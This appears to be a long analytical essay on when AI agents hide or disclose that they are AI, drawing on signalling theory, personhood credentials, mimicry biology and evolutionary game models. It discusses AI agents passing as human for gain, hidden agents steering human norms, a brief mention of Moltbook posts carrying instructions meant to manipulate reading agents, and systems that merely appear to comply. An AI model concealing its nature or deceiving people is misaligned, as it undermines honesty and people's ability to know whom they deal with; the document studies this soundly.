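In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw only the decisions identified ChatGPT's no better than chance, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they also saw a short written justification for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's justifications were more technical than people's and often referred to expected payoffs. The experiment used an early ChatGPT, and newer models can win Turing tests, so written justifications are now a less reliable way to identify an AI.

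An agent's decisions may instead become a better sign that it is AI. Raters could recognize ChatGPT in the prisoner's dilemma because it always cooperated, which people don't. An agent that becomes fairer, quicker or more dependable than any human is easier to identify unless it limits those qualities. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost nearly a third of its persuasive effect when it wrote at human length and speed. So the more an agent surpasses people, the more it has to give up to be mistaken for one, which lowers H even if d stays small.

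A new model usually brings several of these improvements at once, and they can offset each other. In the restaurant example, where the chance of discovery was 0.2, hiding was worth 1.6 more per request than disclosing. Disclosure would have broken even if restaurants had accepted 70% of requests from a known AI instead of 50%. If a new model halves the chance of discovery to 0.1, hiding is worth 2.3 more, and the break-even acceptance rate rises to about 76%. But if parties booked by the new model also arrive with the right number of diners more often than parties booked by humans, restaurants may come to accept 80% of its disclosed requests, which would make disclosing worth more than hiding. Restaurants can learn that the model's bookings are more reliable only from bookings they know an AI made.

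## When is a claim to be an AI or a human believed?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told people whether they were dealing with an AI. Outside the laboratory, the agent or its deployer usually tells them, and anyone can type "I am an AI" or "I am a human". Economists have three classic models of when to believe such claims, one for each kind of claim: those that are free to make and impossible to check, those that take money or effort to fake, and those that come with proof. In each model, an outcome is *separating* if humans and agents behave differently enough for a partner to tell them apart, and *pooling* if they don't.

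### Claims that cost nothing

In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of *cheap talk*, a sender knows something and a receiver acts on what the sender says. Lying carries no penalty, so the receiver can believe a message only to the extent that both sides want the same action. In their best-known example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to guess somewhat too high. The higher the sender wants the guess to be above the true number, the vaguer a message has to be to remain believable. If the sender wants the guess to be too high by 0.25 or more, the receiver can learn nothing from any message.

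For a claim to be an AI or a human, the outcome depends on what each kind would like its partner to think:

| Agents want to pass for | Humans want to pass for | What the claims convey |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans | Nothing, because everyone claims to be human |
| AIs | AIs | Nothing, because everyone claims to be an AI |
| AIs | Humans | The truth, because nobody gains by lying |
| Humans | AIs | Nothing, because both kinds would lie |

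Wherever there is a disclosure penalty, the first row applies and "I am a human" is uninformative. "I am an AI" is more credible because anyone who says it is penalized, and so must have some outside reason to say it, such as a legal duty or a deployer's instruction. Agents have such reasons, but humans rarely do. As long as people penalize AI, they can usually believe a claim to be an AI but will seldom hear one.

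If people come to prefer AI, the second row applies. Humans then gain by claiming to be AIs, so the claim stops being informative just when AI agents have the most reason to make it. Jiang and colleagues' agents avoided this problem because the researchers assigned the labels and human candidates couldn't use the AI one. In the second half of the ten-round game, a human candidate with an AI label who still kept 17.8 points from each investment would have earned about 9.6 points a round instead of 6.9. If many humans had used the AI label, selectors would have learned to distrust it.

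A partner also has to know what the sender is trying to achieve, which can be hard to tell when the sender is an AI. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI adviser whose payoff depends on the conversation, not on what the user does afterwards. In one example, a rational user gains nothing from an AI that states only facts, because the AI chooses facts that make its advice seem helpful.

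### Humans who posed as agents

Humans have posed as agents on Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026 and admitted only AI agents as members. Posts in which agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness or start a religion drew worldwide attention. Few people would have cared about the same posts from a human, so humans had a reason to pose as AIs there.

People could easily pose as AI agents on Moltbook. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz gained access to credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site. Nagli said nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article saying that many of the viral comments came from "people posing as bots". *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes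 people who got past the site's agent verification to post spam and text containing instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read it.

The number of impostors is unknown. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. Many of the agents ran on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, so irregular gaps between posts suggest that a person intervened. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 54.8% as human-influenced; 15.3% looked autonomous, and the rest were unclear.

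However, an irregular posting pattern, which more than half of the accounts had, doesn't prove that a person was posing as an agent. Someone who tells their agent to post immediately leaves the same pattern as someone who types the post. Li's main check has the same limitation. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts.

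### Claims that are costly to fake

In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find education easier. A degree can then identify able applicants even if it teaches them nothing useful, because the others don't find it worth the effort. In general, a signal separates two kinds of sender if it is worth its cost to one kind and not to the other. Let G be what a sender gains when a partner believes it is human. A signal of being human works when

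**cost to a human < G < cost to an agent.**

The two kinds pool if both costs are below G, because both send the signal, or if both costs are above G, because neither does.

Slang, typos and a believable life story used to make a claim to be human believable because machines produced them badly. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, GPT-4.5, given only a persona prompt, used them so well that judges picked it as the human more often than the real people, so an AI agent can now produce them with almost no effort.

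When a signal of being human becomes easier to fake, humans can lose more even while the signal still works. Suppose a person can show they are human by staying on a live video call, which loses them 1 point a minute. An agent faking the call loses 2 points a minute, and the gain from being believed, G, is 4 points. A call of just over two minutes deters agents, and a human loses about 2 points. If better software reduces the agent's loss to 1.25 points a minute, the call must last just over 3.2 minutes, and a human loses about 3.2 points. Once the agent's loss falls to 1 point a minute, any call long enough to deter agents also deters humans.

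*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) finds the same effect among job applicants who can buy AI help with their application letters. Weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so stronger ones may have to write much better letters to stand out. This extra effort can outweigh what AI saves, so total welfare can be lower than without AI even if employers still identify the strong applicants correctly. Employers can also use evidence that is harder for AI to imitate, such as a supervised work trial. A human could similarly prove they are human by meeting their partner in person, but that would take far too much effort for a restaurant booking.

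To prove it is an AI, an agent needs a task that is easy for machines and hard for people. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, propose a speed-reading test in which the test-taker must understand a series of texts, act on them and remember them from one step to the next, within a time limit too short for a person. They tried it on agents using several language models, but simulated the human test-takers with a model of human cognition. A person could also pass by having an agent take the test, then write the subsequent messages themselves.

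Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, want to keep simple scripts from posing as AI agents and flooding services meant for agents. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the paper's reading questions correctly, using about 1,650 tokens (word fragments) per question on average. A patient human could presumably answer them too. Xu and Li also trained classifiers on the browsing behaviour of twelve people, six scripts and three agents, and the classifiers were right 95.8% of the time. They might catch a person posing as an agent, though twelve people are too few to show how well they would work in general.

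### Claims that come with proof

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed claims that a receiver can check. The sender may stay silent but can't lie. Their models predict that silence won't protect senders with something to hide.

Suppose five agents return 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 points on an investment, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all stay silent, investors expect the average, 15, from each. The agents that return 17 and 19 do better by proving it. The average of those still silent is then 13, so the agent that returns 15 proves it too. That leaves 11 and 13, with an average of 12, so the agent that returns 13 also proves its figure. Only the worst agent has no reason to prove anything, and investors can infer its return from its silence. Economists call this *unravelling*.

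The same reasoning applies to proving that one is an AI. In Jiang and colleagues' first study, humans returned an average of 11.4 points on an investment of 10, and agents returned 19.1. Suppose that half of the candidates are agents and that selectors know these averages. If no candidate proves what it is, selectors expect about 15.2 points from each. An agent that proves it is an AI raises the expected return to 19.1, a gain of about 3.9. Proof therefore benefits the agent if selectors, out of prejudice, mark down a known AI by less than about 3.9 points.

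This assumes that selectors don't mark down a candidate who only might be an AI. If they took off k/2 when a candidate was equally likely to be an AI or a human, the break-even value of k would double to 7.7. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, people treated an unknown partner like a human even though they expected others to use ChatGPT, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

Silence also becomes less attractive as other agents prove that they are AI. If all the others have done so, selectors assume a silent candidate is human and expect only 11.4 points, so the last silent agent gains by proving itself if k is below 7.7. When k is between 3.9 and 7.7, the market can settle with either every agent silent or every agent proving itself. With k = 5, for example, a proven agent is worth 14.1 to selectors, less than a silent agent when all are silent, so no agent gains by going first. Once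 about 46% of agents have proved themselves, the rest do better by following, but all of them end up worse off than when everyone was silent.

If agents instead return 11.4 and humans 19.1, an agent that proves it is an AI lowers its expected return from about 15.2 to 11.4, even if selectors have no prejudice. Agents therefore prefer to pool with humans. Humans gain about 3.9 by proving they are human, and if they all do so, selectors can identify every agent by its silence. Agents can keep pooling only as long as humans have no good way to prove they are human.

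### How could an agent or a human prove it?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines an *agent identifier* as an indication of whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes of which one. The deployer attaches it to certain outputs, such as purchases, and can link it to an "agent card" with more information. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as each aeroplane has its own registration. Anyone about to deal with that instance could look up the information attached to it. Chan thinks IDs are most warranted when an AI makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

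Identifiers help agents that want their partners to recognize them, but a deployer that wants its agent to pass as human can leave the identifier off. Xu and colleagues point out that even a valid identifier doesn't prove that an AI is at work, because a person or a script could use the same credential. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

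A *personhood credential* proves that its holder is a human without revealing which one. The idea, as set out in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Someone enrols with an issuer, such as a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and requires regular renewal or re-authentication to limit theft and transfer.

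The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each website sees a different pseudonym. Even if the websites and the issuer pooled their records, they couldn't use the credential to trace what the holder does online. A website can still count how often each credential has been used there and limit the number of accounts per person. Moltbook had no such limit. According to Huamani, about 17,000 people owned the more than 1.6 million agents registered there, and Nagli had his own agent register a million accounts.

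If credentials were widespread, a partner's failure to show one would be informative. The table continues the reversed example, in which half of the partners are agents that return 11.4 points and half are humans who return 19.1 points.

| Share of humans who prove they are human | Chance that a silent partner is an AI | Expected return from a silent partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 15.2 |
| 50% | 67% | 14.0 |
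| 80% | 83% | 12.7 |
| 95% | 95% | 11.8 |

Nobody has to detect the agents or persuade them to disclose. But the rarer agents are, the more humans must prove they are human before silence is strong evidence that a partner is an AI. If one partner in ten is an agent and 80% of humans have proved they are human, a silent partner is still more likely to be a human than an AI.

Adler and colleagues apply unravelling to disclosed agents as well. An agent could use its owner's credential to prove that a real person stands behind it without revealing who. A website could suspend the credential if the agent caused harm. Agents with trustworthy owners would have a strong reason to provide this proof, and people would grow suspicious of agents that didn't. Godazgar and colleagues found little benefit from telling people that an AI was acting for a human. But their participants had no way to hold that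 human to account, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a credential that the owner could lose.

### Objections to proof of personhood

A personhood credential shows that a person signed up but doesn't show that the same person is typing. If one credential can verify unlimited accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge, where people verify accounts and then hand them to AIs. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Even if each person could verify only one account, a dating-site user could hand theirs to an agent and have it deceive matches.

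Limiting how often a credential can be used makes lending it less profitable but doesn't prevent it. In the restaurant example, an undetected agent gained 3 points per request by passing as human, so it would need 20 requests to recover a 60-point rental fee. A booking site that allowed each credential ten requests a month would make a one-month rental unprofitable and inconvenience few human diners. The limit would do little against a scam that earns thousands from a single victim.

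Credentials can also harm people who don't have one. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and warn that refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. A government could also deny credentials to dissidents. In the table, when 80% of humans have proved what they are, a human who can't is worth 12.7 points to partners instead of 19.1, despite behaving no differently from other humans. This harm grows as credentials become more effective at exposing hidden agents.

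The privacy objection is mainly about risks that cryptography doesn't prevent. Websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest one could pretend that a credential needs renewal and ask for a photo of a passport. Unravelling also puts pressure on people to use a voluntary credential, because those who decline look like AIs. Adler and colleagues worry that if abuse continues among verified people, users may feel pressure to reveal more about themselves to show that they are trustworthy. Unravelling would then erode human anonymity as well as expose hidden agents.

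### Why unravelling may stop short

A modest cost of proof can stop unravelling early. If proof costs 2.5 points in the five-agent example, the agent that returns 19 still gains by providing it, and then the agent that returns 17 does too. The three remaining agents have an average return of 13. The best of them would gain only 2 points from proof, which is less than the cost, so it stays silent and investors can't tell it from the other two.

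Unravelling also requires receivers to notice when a sender discloses nothing and to draw the right conclusion. A busy restaurant owner reading booking requests is unlikely to wonder why one has no credential.

Receivers may also not know whether a partner who shows no credential could have shown one. If few people have credentials, the lack of one is almost no evidence that a partner is an AI. This could keep credentials from spreading, because humans have less reason to get one while partners accept people without them. AI agents that prefer to avoid being told apart from humans benefit from this uncertainty, since they can pass for humans who never got a credential.

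*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use information about AI products of uneven quality. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw no information about the systems' quality. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones.

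Without the scores, participants picked bad systems about as often as they would have by chance, and their estimates of how many were bad didn't improve significantly over time. They overestimated the number when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. This is a problem for the worked examples above, which assume that partners know how common agents are and how they behave.

With the scores, participants delegated about as often as without them but chose better systems. Each correct decision was worth 30 coins. Over ten decisions, participants with the scores earned 36 more coins when three systems were bad, 24 more when six were, and 8 more when nine were, though the last gain was not statistically significant. The share of high-scoring systems that are good falls from 88% with three bad systems to 25% with nine, so a high score is less informative. An AI label would lose value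 in the same way if many humans carried it.

Another 30 participants saw complete information about the ten systems and could identify the only good one with certainty. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment. So even an agent with perfect proof of its quality may not win every customer who would benefit from it. However, these participants were choosing between an AI and their own judgement, and people may be less reluctant to replace another human with an AI than to replace themselves.

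Erlei and colleagues' experiment covers only the receivers' side of unravelling. The researchers decided what participants saw, so no seller chose whether to disclose. The information was also about quality, not about being an AI. Erlei and colleagues note that real sellers often disclose selectively, make bad news hard to find or make their products hard to compare. They cite research on nutrition labels in which makers of healthier food tended to disclose voluntarily, while makers of less healthy food often didn't. Mandatory labels still shifted demand, which suggests that shoppers had not been treating a missing label as a bad sign.

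## What happens to a mixed population when many agents hide?

In the restaurant example, restaurants accepted 80% of the requests they believed came from humans. That rate can't last if more and more of those requests come from agents whose bookings turn out worse. Restaurants would start refusing unlabelled requests, which would lower H for every hidden agent and also for humans, whose requests are unlabelled too. Biologists call this *frequency dependence*, meaning that how well a strategy does depends on how common it is.

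### Butterflies and cleaner fish

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless mimic looks like a species that predators have learned to avoid. Some females of the swallowtail *Papilio polytes* resemble an unpalatable butterfly, while others look like the males. *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes* (Tsurui‐Sato, Sato and colleagues, 2019) compared five Japanese islands and found a larger share of mimics where the unpalatable species was more abundant. How closely the islands' populations were related didn't explain the pattern. After the unpalatable species settled on one island, Miyako, the share of mimics there rose quickly between 1975 and 1989. In theory, the share stops rising when mimics and non-mimics survive equally well.

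The success of mimicry depends on the number of mimics relative to the models they imitate. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) contrasts this with cases where a form benefits from being rare within its own species. For AI, the equivalent ratio is the number of hidden agents per human, so if agents are scarce, all of them could hide without making people suspicious.

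The false cleanerfish is a closer comparison to a hidden agent than a butterfly is, because it benefits when others approach, while the butterfly benefits when birds stay away. The false cleanerfish resembles a wrasse that eats parasites off larger fish, and it bites the fins of fish that invite it to clean them. According to *Who Resembles Whom?*, a fish sometimes invites the same impostor several times in quick succession before avoiding it, but experienced fish learn to tell it from the wrasse. The impostor also has other food, and *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* cites fieldwork in which it fed mainly on tubeworms. Likewise, an agent that can earn enough while disclosing that it is AI has less need to hide.

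*Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* argues that a predator with plenty of other prey can avoid a suspicious butterfly without testing whether it is unpalatable, which protects mimics. A restaurant with plenty of other customers can likewise refuse a suspicious booking without checking it, but the refusal hurts an agent that is hiding that it is AI.

### Fifty humans and fifty agents

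A small calculation with invented numbers shows where the limit lies. A population contains 50 humans, each worth 12 to a partner, and 50 agents, each worth 6. Partners can instead take an outside option worth 10, so they refuse disclosed agents. They know how many agents hide but not which ones.

| Agents that hide | Unlabelled partners | Average value of an unlabelled partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12.0 |
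| 10 | 60 | 11.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 90 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 100 | 9.0 |

Unlabelled partners are worth accepting as long as no more than 25 of the 50 agents hide. If a 26th hides, the average falls just below 10 and partners refuse everyone without a label, including all 50 humans. The 26th agent gains nothing by hiding, and the 50 humans and 25 agents who were already unlabelled lose their deals.

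In general, the limit on hidden agents is the number of humans multiplied by (12 − 10)/(10 − 6), or half an agent per human. If the outside option were worth 8, the limit would be two per human, and all 50 agents could hide safely. If it were worth 11, the limit would be only 10 agents. An agent worth at least as much as the outside option would never push the average below it. Mimics sometimes avoid the limit this way. *Mimicry in viceroy butterflies is dependent on abundance of the model queen* (Prudic, Timmermann and colleagues, 2019) found that viceroy butterflies are more unpalatable where the species they resemble is scarce.

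Nothing in the calculation so far brings the number of hidden agents back down to 25. Once partners refuse everyone, hidden and disclosed agents both earn nothing, so no agent has a reason to change. All 50 agents could keep hiding, with nobody dealing with anybody.

That changes if hiding has a cost. Suppose a hidden agent earns 4 when a partner accepts it, and hiding costs 1, perhaps because the agent has to write slowly to seem human. If partners refuse all unlabelled requests, a hidden agent loses 1, and agents go back to disclosing. If partners accept them all, a hidden agent gains 3, and more agents hide. These effects balance when 25 agents hide and partners accept a quarter of unlabelled requests, because a hidden agent's expected earnings, a quarter of 4, then equal the cost of hiding. Income that an agent could earn by disclosing has the same effect as a cost of hiding.

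In this balance, reducing what an agent loses by hiding doesn't increase the number of hidden agents. If the loss falls to 0.4, still only 25 agents hide, but partners accept just one unlabelled request in ten. Humans bear most of the damage, because partners always accepted their requests when no agents hid. Partners get 10 on average, the same as if there were no humans worth 12. No agents would hide if they lost more than 4 by doing so.

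The calculation assumes that partners know the exact share of hidden agents, which real people don't. If people give unknown partners the benefit of the doubt, as Dvorak and colleagues' players did, trust in unlabelled partners might last well past the limit and then fall suddenly. Jiang and colleagues' selectors slowly stopped investing when candidates carried no labels, but they faced the opposite problem, because the humans in that study had become a poor investment.

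### Hidden agents that reward fairness

Besides making people warier, hidden agents can change how people treat one another. In the same paper that supplied the honesty condition in the ultimatum game, Cimpeanu and Stewart also model a population in which a minority of hidden agents try to make people fairer.

Each person has one offer, p, and one acceptance threshold, q, and uses them with everyone, because they can't tell agents from humans. People copy others who earn more, and occasionally change their offer or threshold slightly. Without agents, offers and thresholds both tend to fall towards zero, so people offer almost nothing and accept almost anything.

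The agents never change their behaviour. As in the honesty condition, they accept an offer with probability f(p), which rises with the offer, and they offer exactly a person's threshold with probability α. Let γ be the share of a person's encounters that are with agents. In each encounter, the person proposes once and responds once, so their average payoff is

**W = (1 − γ) × payoff from humans + γ[(1 − p)f(p) + αq].**

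Agents therefore reward people both for offering more and for demanding more. To see where this leads, Cimpeanu and Stewart start with everyone using the same offer and threshold, then check whether one person who changed slightly would earn more and so be copied.

Suppose everyone's offer equals everyone's threshold. A person who offers slightly less gets refused by every human, so offers can't easily fall. A person who offers slightly more loses the extra amount to humans, who would have accepted the old offer, but has more offers accepted by agents. Offering more pays when

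**(1 − p)f′(p) − f(p) > (1 − γ)/γ,**

where f′(p) is how steeply acceptance rises at that offer. If a tenth of encounters are with agents, the right side is 9, because the loss to humans comes up nine times as often as the gain from agents.

If agents accept an offer of 0.25 half the time (p<sub>c</sub> = 0.25), the left side is largest very close to that offer, where f is 0.5 and f′ is θ/4. Setting 0.75 × θ/4 − 0.5 equal to 9 gives θ ≈ 50.7, and using the exact peak gives 50.5, so the slope of 10 in the earlier examples is much too gentle. An agent with a slope of 50.5 accepts an offer of 0.3 about 93% of the time and an offer of 0.2 only about 7% of the time.

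### Three outcomes

**Fairness spreads** if the slope is steep enough and people start out reasonably generous. With θ = 60, offering more increases the payoff for offers between about 0.23 and 0.26. As offers rise, thresholds rise too, because demanding what everyone already offers loses nothing and brings better offers from agents. Both settle at about 0.26. "Fair" here means the standard that the agents set, which is only about a quarter of the pie.

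Selfishness persists if people start out offering next to nothing. The agents refuse nearly every offer below 0.2, so a person who raises an offer from 0 to 0.005 gets no reward. When the agents' acceptance rises steeply with the offer (θ = 60), they would have to account for practically every encounter to be sure of dislodging selfishness. With θ = 10, about 62% would be enough, because a gentler slope rewards small improvements. A small minority of agents needs a steep slope to outweigh humans, but a steep slope rewards only people whose offers are already near the agents' standard.

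**People deal fairly with agents but reject one another** if thresholds start out higher than offers. People's deals with each other are already failing, so a person who demands still more loses nothing with humans and gains from agents. Thresholds climb to 0.5, the highest the model allows. Offers now matter only to agents and settle where (1 − p)f′(p) = f(p), which is about 0.31 when θ = 60. Agents accept that offer and humans refuse it. Nobody intends to treat the two differently, since each person makes the same offer to all. (The paper's methods section applies this last calculation whenever offers and thresholds differ, but it holds only when offers are the lower of the two.)

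The table shows the payoffs in the three outcomes, calculated with the paper's formulas and assuming that θ = 60, a tenth of encounters are with agents, and agents always guess thresholds correctly.

| Outcome | Offer | Threshold | Person's average payoff per encounter | Agent's payoff per encounter with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness spreads | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Selfishness persists | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
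| People reject one another | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Selfishness reduces people's average earnings only slightly, because everyone plays both roles and no pie is wasted. In the third outcome, people earn nothing from one another. A project to make people fairer therefore risks far more than it could gain. Agents also earn the most when people are selfish, so a deployer interested only in profit would have no reason to promote fairness.

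Cimpeanu and Stewart simulated 100 humans from a grid of starting points, and a substantial share of those points led to each outcome. But the third outcome probably wouldn't last as long outside the model, because offers in the simulations changed by only 0.005 at a time, and a person who offers 0.315 instead of 0.31 still gets refused. Someone who jumped straight to an even split would gain 0.45 per encounter from humans and lose less than 0.02 from agents, and real people tend to think of an even split on their own. The agents' designers can also prevent the third outcome. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that it disappears if p<sub>c</sub> is 0.5, because people's offers then rise until they meet even the highest threshold.

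All three outcomes depend on agents being hidden. If people knew which partners were agents and could adopt a separate offer and threshold for them, they would offer agents 0.31 and demand 0.5 from them, while people's dealings with each other would evolve as if no agents existed. By the same formulas, people would then earn about 1.02, more than in any row of the table, and agents would earn 0.80, as in the worst row. Labeling agents would protect people from the collapse, but it would also stop agents from influencing how people treat each other.

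### Agents that always help and agents that choose

The same problem arises with cooperation. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of agent in a population of humans who play one-off prisoner's dilemmas and copy each other. *Samaritan* agents always cooperate. *Discriminatory* agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and the main analysis assumes they read people's intentions perfectly.

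Samaritans did better when payoffs had little influence on whom people copied, and discriminatory agents did better when payoffs had a lot. This follows from the payoff formulas. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Samaritans help everyone, so a human who cooperates still earns at least c less than one who defects, no matter how many Samaritans there are. Discriminatory agents help only cooperators, so cooperating earns more than defecting once these agents make up more than roughly c/b of the population. If b is four times c, 100 humans would need 35 discriminatory agents.

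Samaritans instead work by example. They always cooperate, and people can copy them. In the extreme case where 100 humans copy at random, ignoring payoffs, the formulas imply that adding a single Samaritan raises the share of time they all cooperate from 50% to about 99%. A discriminatory agent has no effect in that case because people in the model can't copy it.

Real people probably do not copy machines so readily. The program's behaviour made little difference in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods groups, but people saw only group totals, so they had no clear example to follow.

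*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) moved the comparison to the ultimatum game and separated the roles, as in a labour market where some people always make offers and others always receive them. There are 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Offers and acceptance thresholds are either 0.5 or 0.1. Samaritan proposers always offer 0.5, and Samaritan receivers refuse anything less. Discriminatory proposers know each receiver's threshold in advance and offer exactly that.

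Strict receivers promoted fairness much better than generous proposers did. A strict receiver makes stingy offers unprofitable, whereas a generous proposer gives 0.5 to everyone, so a human receiver gains nothing by demanding it. Song and colleagues found that when people copied others almost purely by payoff, it took about 58 Samaritan receivers to make fairness dominant, and no number of Samaritan proposers was enough alone. Discriminatory proposers had the same effect with only about 8 agents.

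The thresholds are hard to reconcile with the model's payoffs. If every human starts unfair and 58 receivers are strict, a low offer still earns 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57, more than the 0.50 from a fair one. Fair offers earn more only when there are more than 80 strict receivers. With 8 discriminatory proposers, a demanding receiver earns 0.04 and an undemanding one 0.10. Demanding receivers earn more only when there are more than 25 such proposers. By either measure, fewer discriminatory proposers than strict receivers are needed, but an unfair population probably needs more agents to become fair than the paper reports.

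Discriminatory agents were also less reliable at spreading fairness. Fairness took over almost completely in about 50% of the settings Song and colleagues tried with them, compared with 88% of the settings with Samaritans. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the Samaritan settings included up to 100 agents in each role and the discriminatory ones only up to 100 proposers. Song and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper led by Filippo Zimmaro, one of Booker's co-authors, among work showing that simple agents with fixed behaviour can promote prosocial norms.

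### Who recognizes whom?

| Model | What agents know about people | What people know about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cimpeanu and Stewart, population model | Each person's threshold, with accuracy α | Nothing |
| Booker and colleagues | Whether a person will cooperate | Nothing in the main analysis; a variant lets people weigh payoffs differently when copying an agent |
| Song and colleagues | Each receiver's threshold, for discriminatory proposers | Nothing that affects their choices |

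The agents in these models are influential because they have a great deal of information about people, who have almost none about them. A proposer who can't tell strict AI receivers from lenient human ones has to make one offer that suits both. With labels, the proposer could offer 0.5 to the AI and 0.1 to the human. Someone facing a labelled discriminatory agent could cooperate with it and keep defecting against humans.

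The best argument for hiding, apart from the deployer's profit, seems to be that hidden agents can spread a norm that disclosed agents can't. Its weak point is that a disclosed agent could reward people for how they treat *other people*. Booker and colleagues mention reputation as one thing an agent might use to predict behaviour. If an agent helped only people with a record of cooperating with humans, being nice to machines wouldn't be enough to get its help. But the agent would need access to that record, which may intrude on people more than a hidden agent does.

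Disclosure would probably hurt Samaritans more. Their influence depends on people copying them, and people may not see a machine as an example to follow. Booker and colleagues' variant doesn't test this because it has no setting in which people ignore what machines do. It changes only how strongly payoffs affect copying, and even at the lowest setting people copy an agent half the time, however badly it does.

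### Do honest agents make others honest?

An agent that discloses might set an example for other agents as well as for people. The closest model suggests that example alone can backfire. In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) simulated 900 players who copy one another and choose among three strategies. Deceivers mislead others, truth-tellers are honest and trusting, and investigators are honest but give up some of their payoff to check what others tell them. The model concerns deception in general, not hiding that one is an AI.

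At the paper's middle setting, a deceiver beats a truth-teller by 0.1, an investigator beats a deceiver by 0.15, and a truth-teller beats an investigator by 0.25 because checking lowers the investigator's payoff. As in rock-paper-scissors, no strategy wins permanently. Deception spreads among those who don't check, investigators then displace deceivers, and people stop checking once deceivers are rare.

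The researchers then committed some players permanently to telling the truth, which gave deceivers a steady supply of victims. When players interacted with their neighbours on a grid and 13% of all players were committed truth-tellers, 85% of the others became deceivers. Committed investigators instead raised truth-telling among the other players to 66% when they made up 29% of the population. Adding more committed players of either kind beyond these levels weakened the effect.

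Penalties for exposed deceivers didn't stabilize honesty, but this is weak evidence about real penalties because, at the setting used, the formula shrinks the deceiver's loss as the penalty parameter rises, from 0.15 without a penalty to 0.03 when the parameter is 0.8.

Checking also helps in the example with 50 humans and 50 agents. Suppose a partner can pay 0.5 for a test that always identifies an agent, and takes the outside option when it does. The test saves 4 whenever an unlabelled partner is an agent, so it is worth buying if more than one in eight unlabelled partners is an agent, which happens when about seven agents hide. Partners would check often enough to keep the number of hidden agents near seven, instead of 25. If hiding still lowers an agent's payoff by 1, partners would have to check about three-quarters of unlabelled partners to do this. They would accept all the humans,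 because even an unchecked partner is worth about 11.2 on average. Cheap checks can therefore restore most of what humans lose to hidden agents, but they can't remove the last few, because the test isn't worth its price when so few agents hide.

### Could disclosure itself evolve?

No published model seems to both let agents switch between hiding and disclosing based on which earns more and let people change how they treat a known AI. Cimpeanu and Stewart's simulation method comes close, because it lets people's attitudes, c<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>q</sub>, change by imitation along with offers and thresholds. But they report no results on how those attitudes evolve, and they leave the long-run question open.

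*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models human responses that do evolve, but it concerns whether AI systems help people, not whether they disclose that they are AI. AI systems that share weights and infrastructure can fail together, and people can choose which ones to restore. If people mostly restore the systems that helped them, helping can spread among AIs even though it uses up resources. But telling helpful systems from others takes effort and benefits everyone, so people who leave that work to others do better. The people who make the effort can then die out, which removes the AIs' incentive to help. Lo and Zhao also find that when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly, harsh penalties can favour systems that merely appear to comply.

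A partner who checks for hidden agents avoids a bad deal and also discourages agents from hiding from everyone else. Partners who consider only their own benefit will check too little. A rule that punishes agents for seeming artificial, without a reliable test, could reward the agents that imitate humans most convincingly.

Who owns the agents could affect how many hide as much as evolution does. Han and colleagues note that models of mixed populations usually treat agents as independent, although one company may control many of them. In the 50/50 example, independent agents can easily push the number hiding past 25, because each ignores the harm to the rest. A single firm running all 50 would stop at 25, because it would lose every deal if a 26th agent hid. Humans would then keep their deals, but partners would get no more than their outside option.

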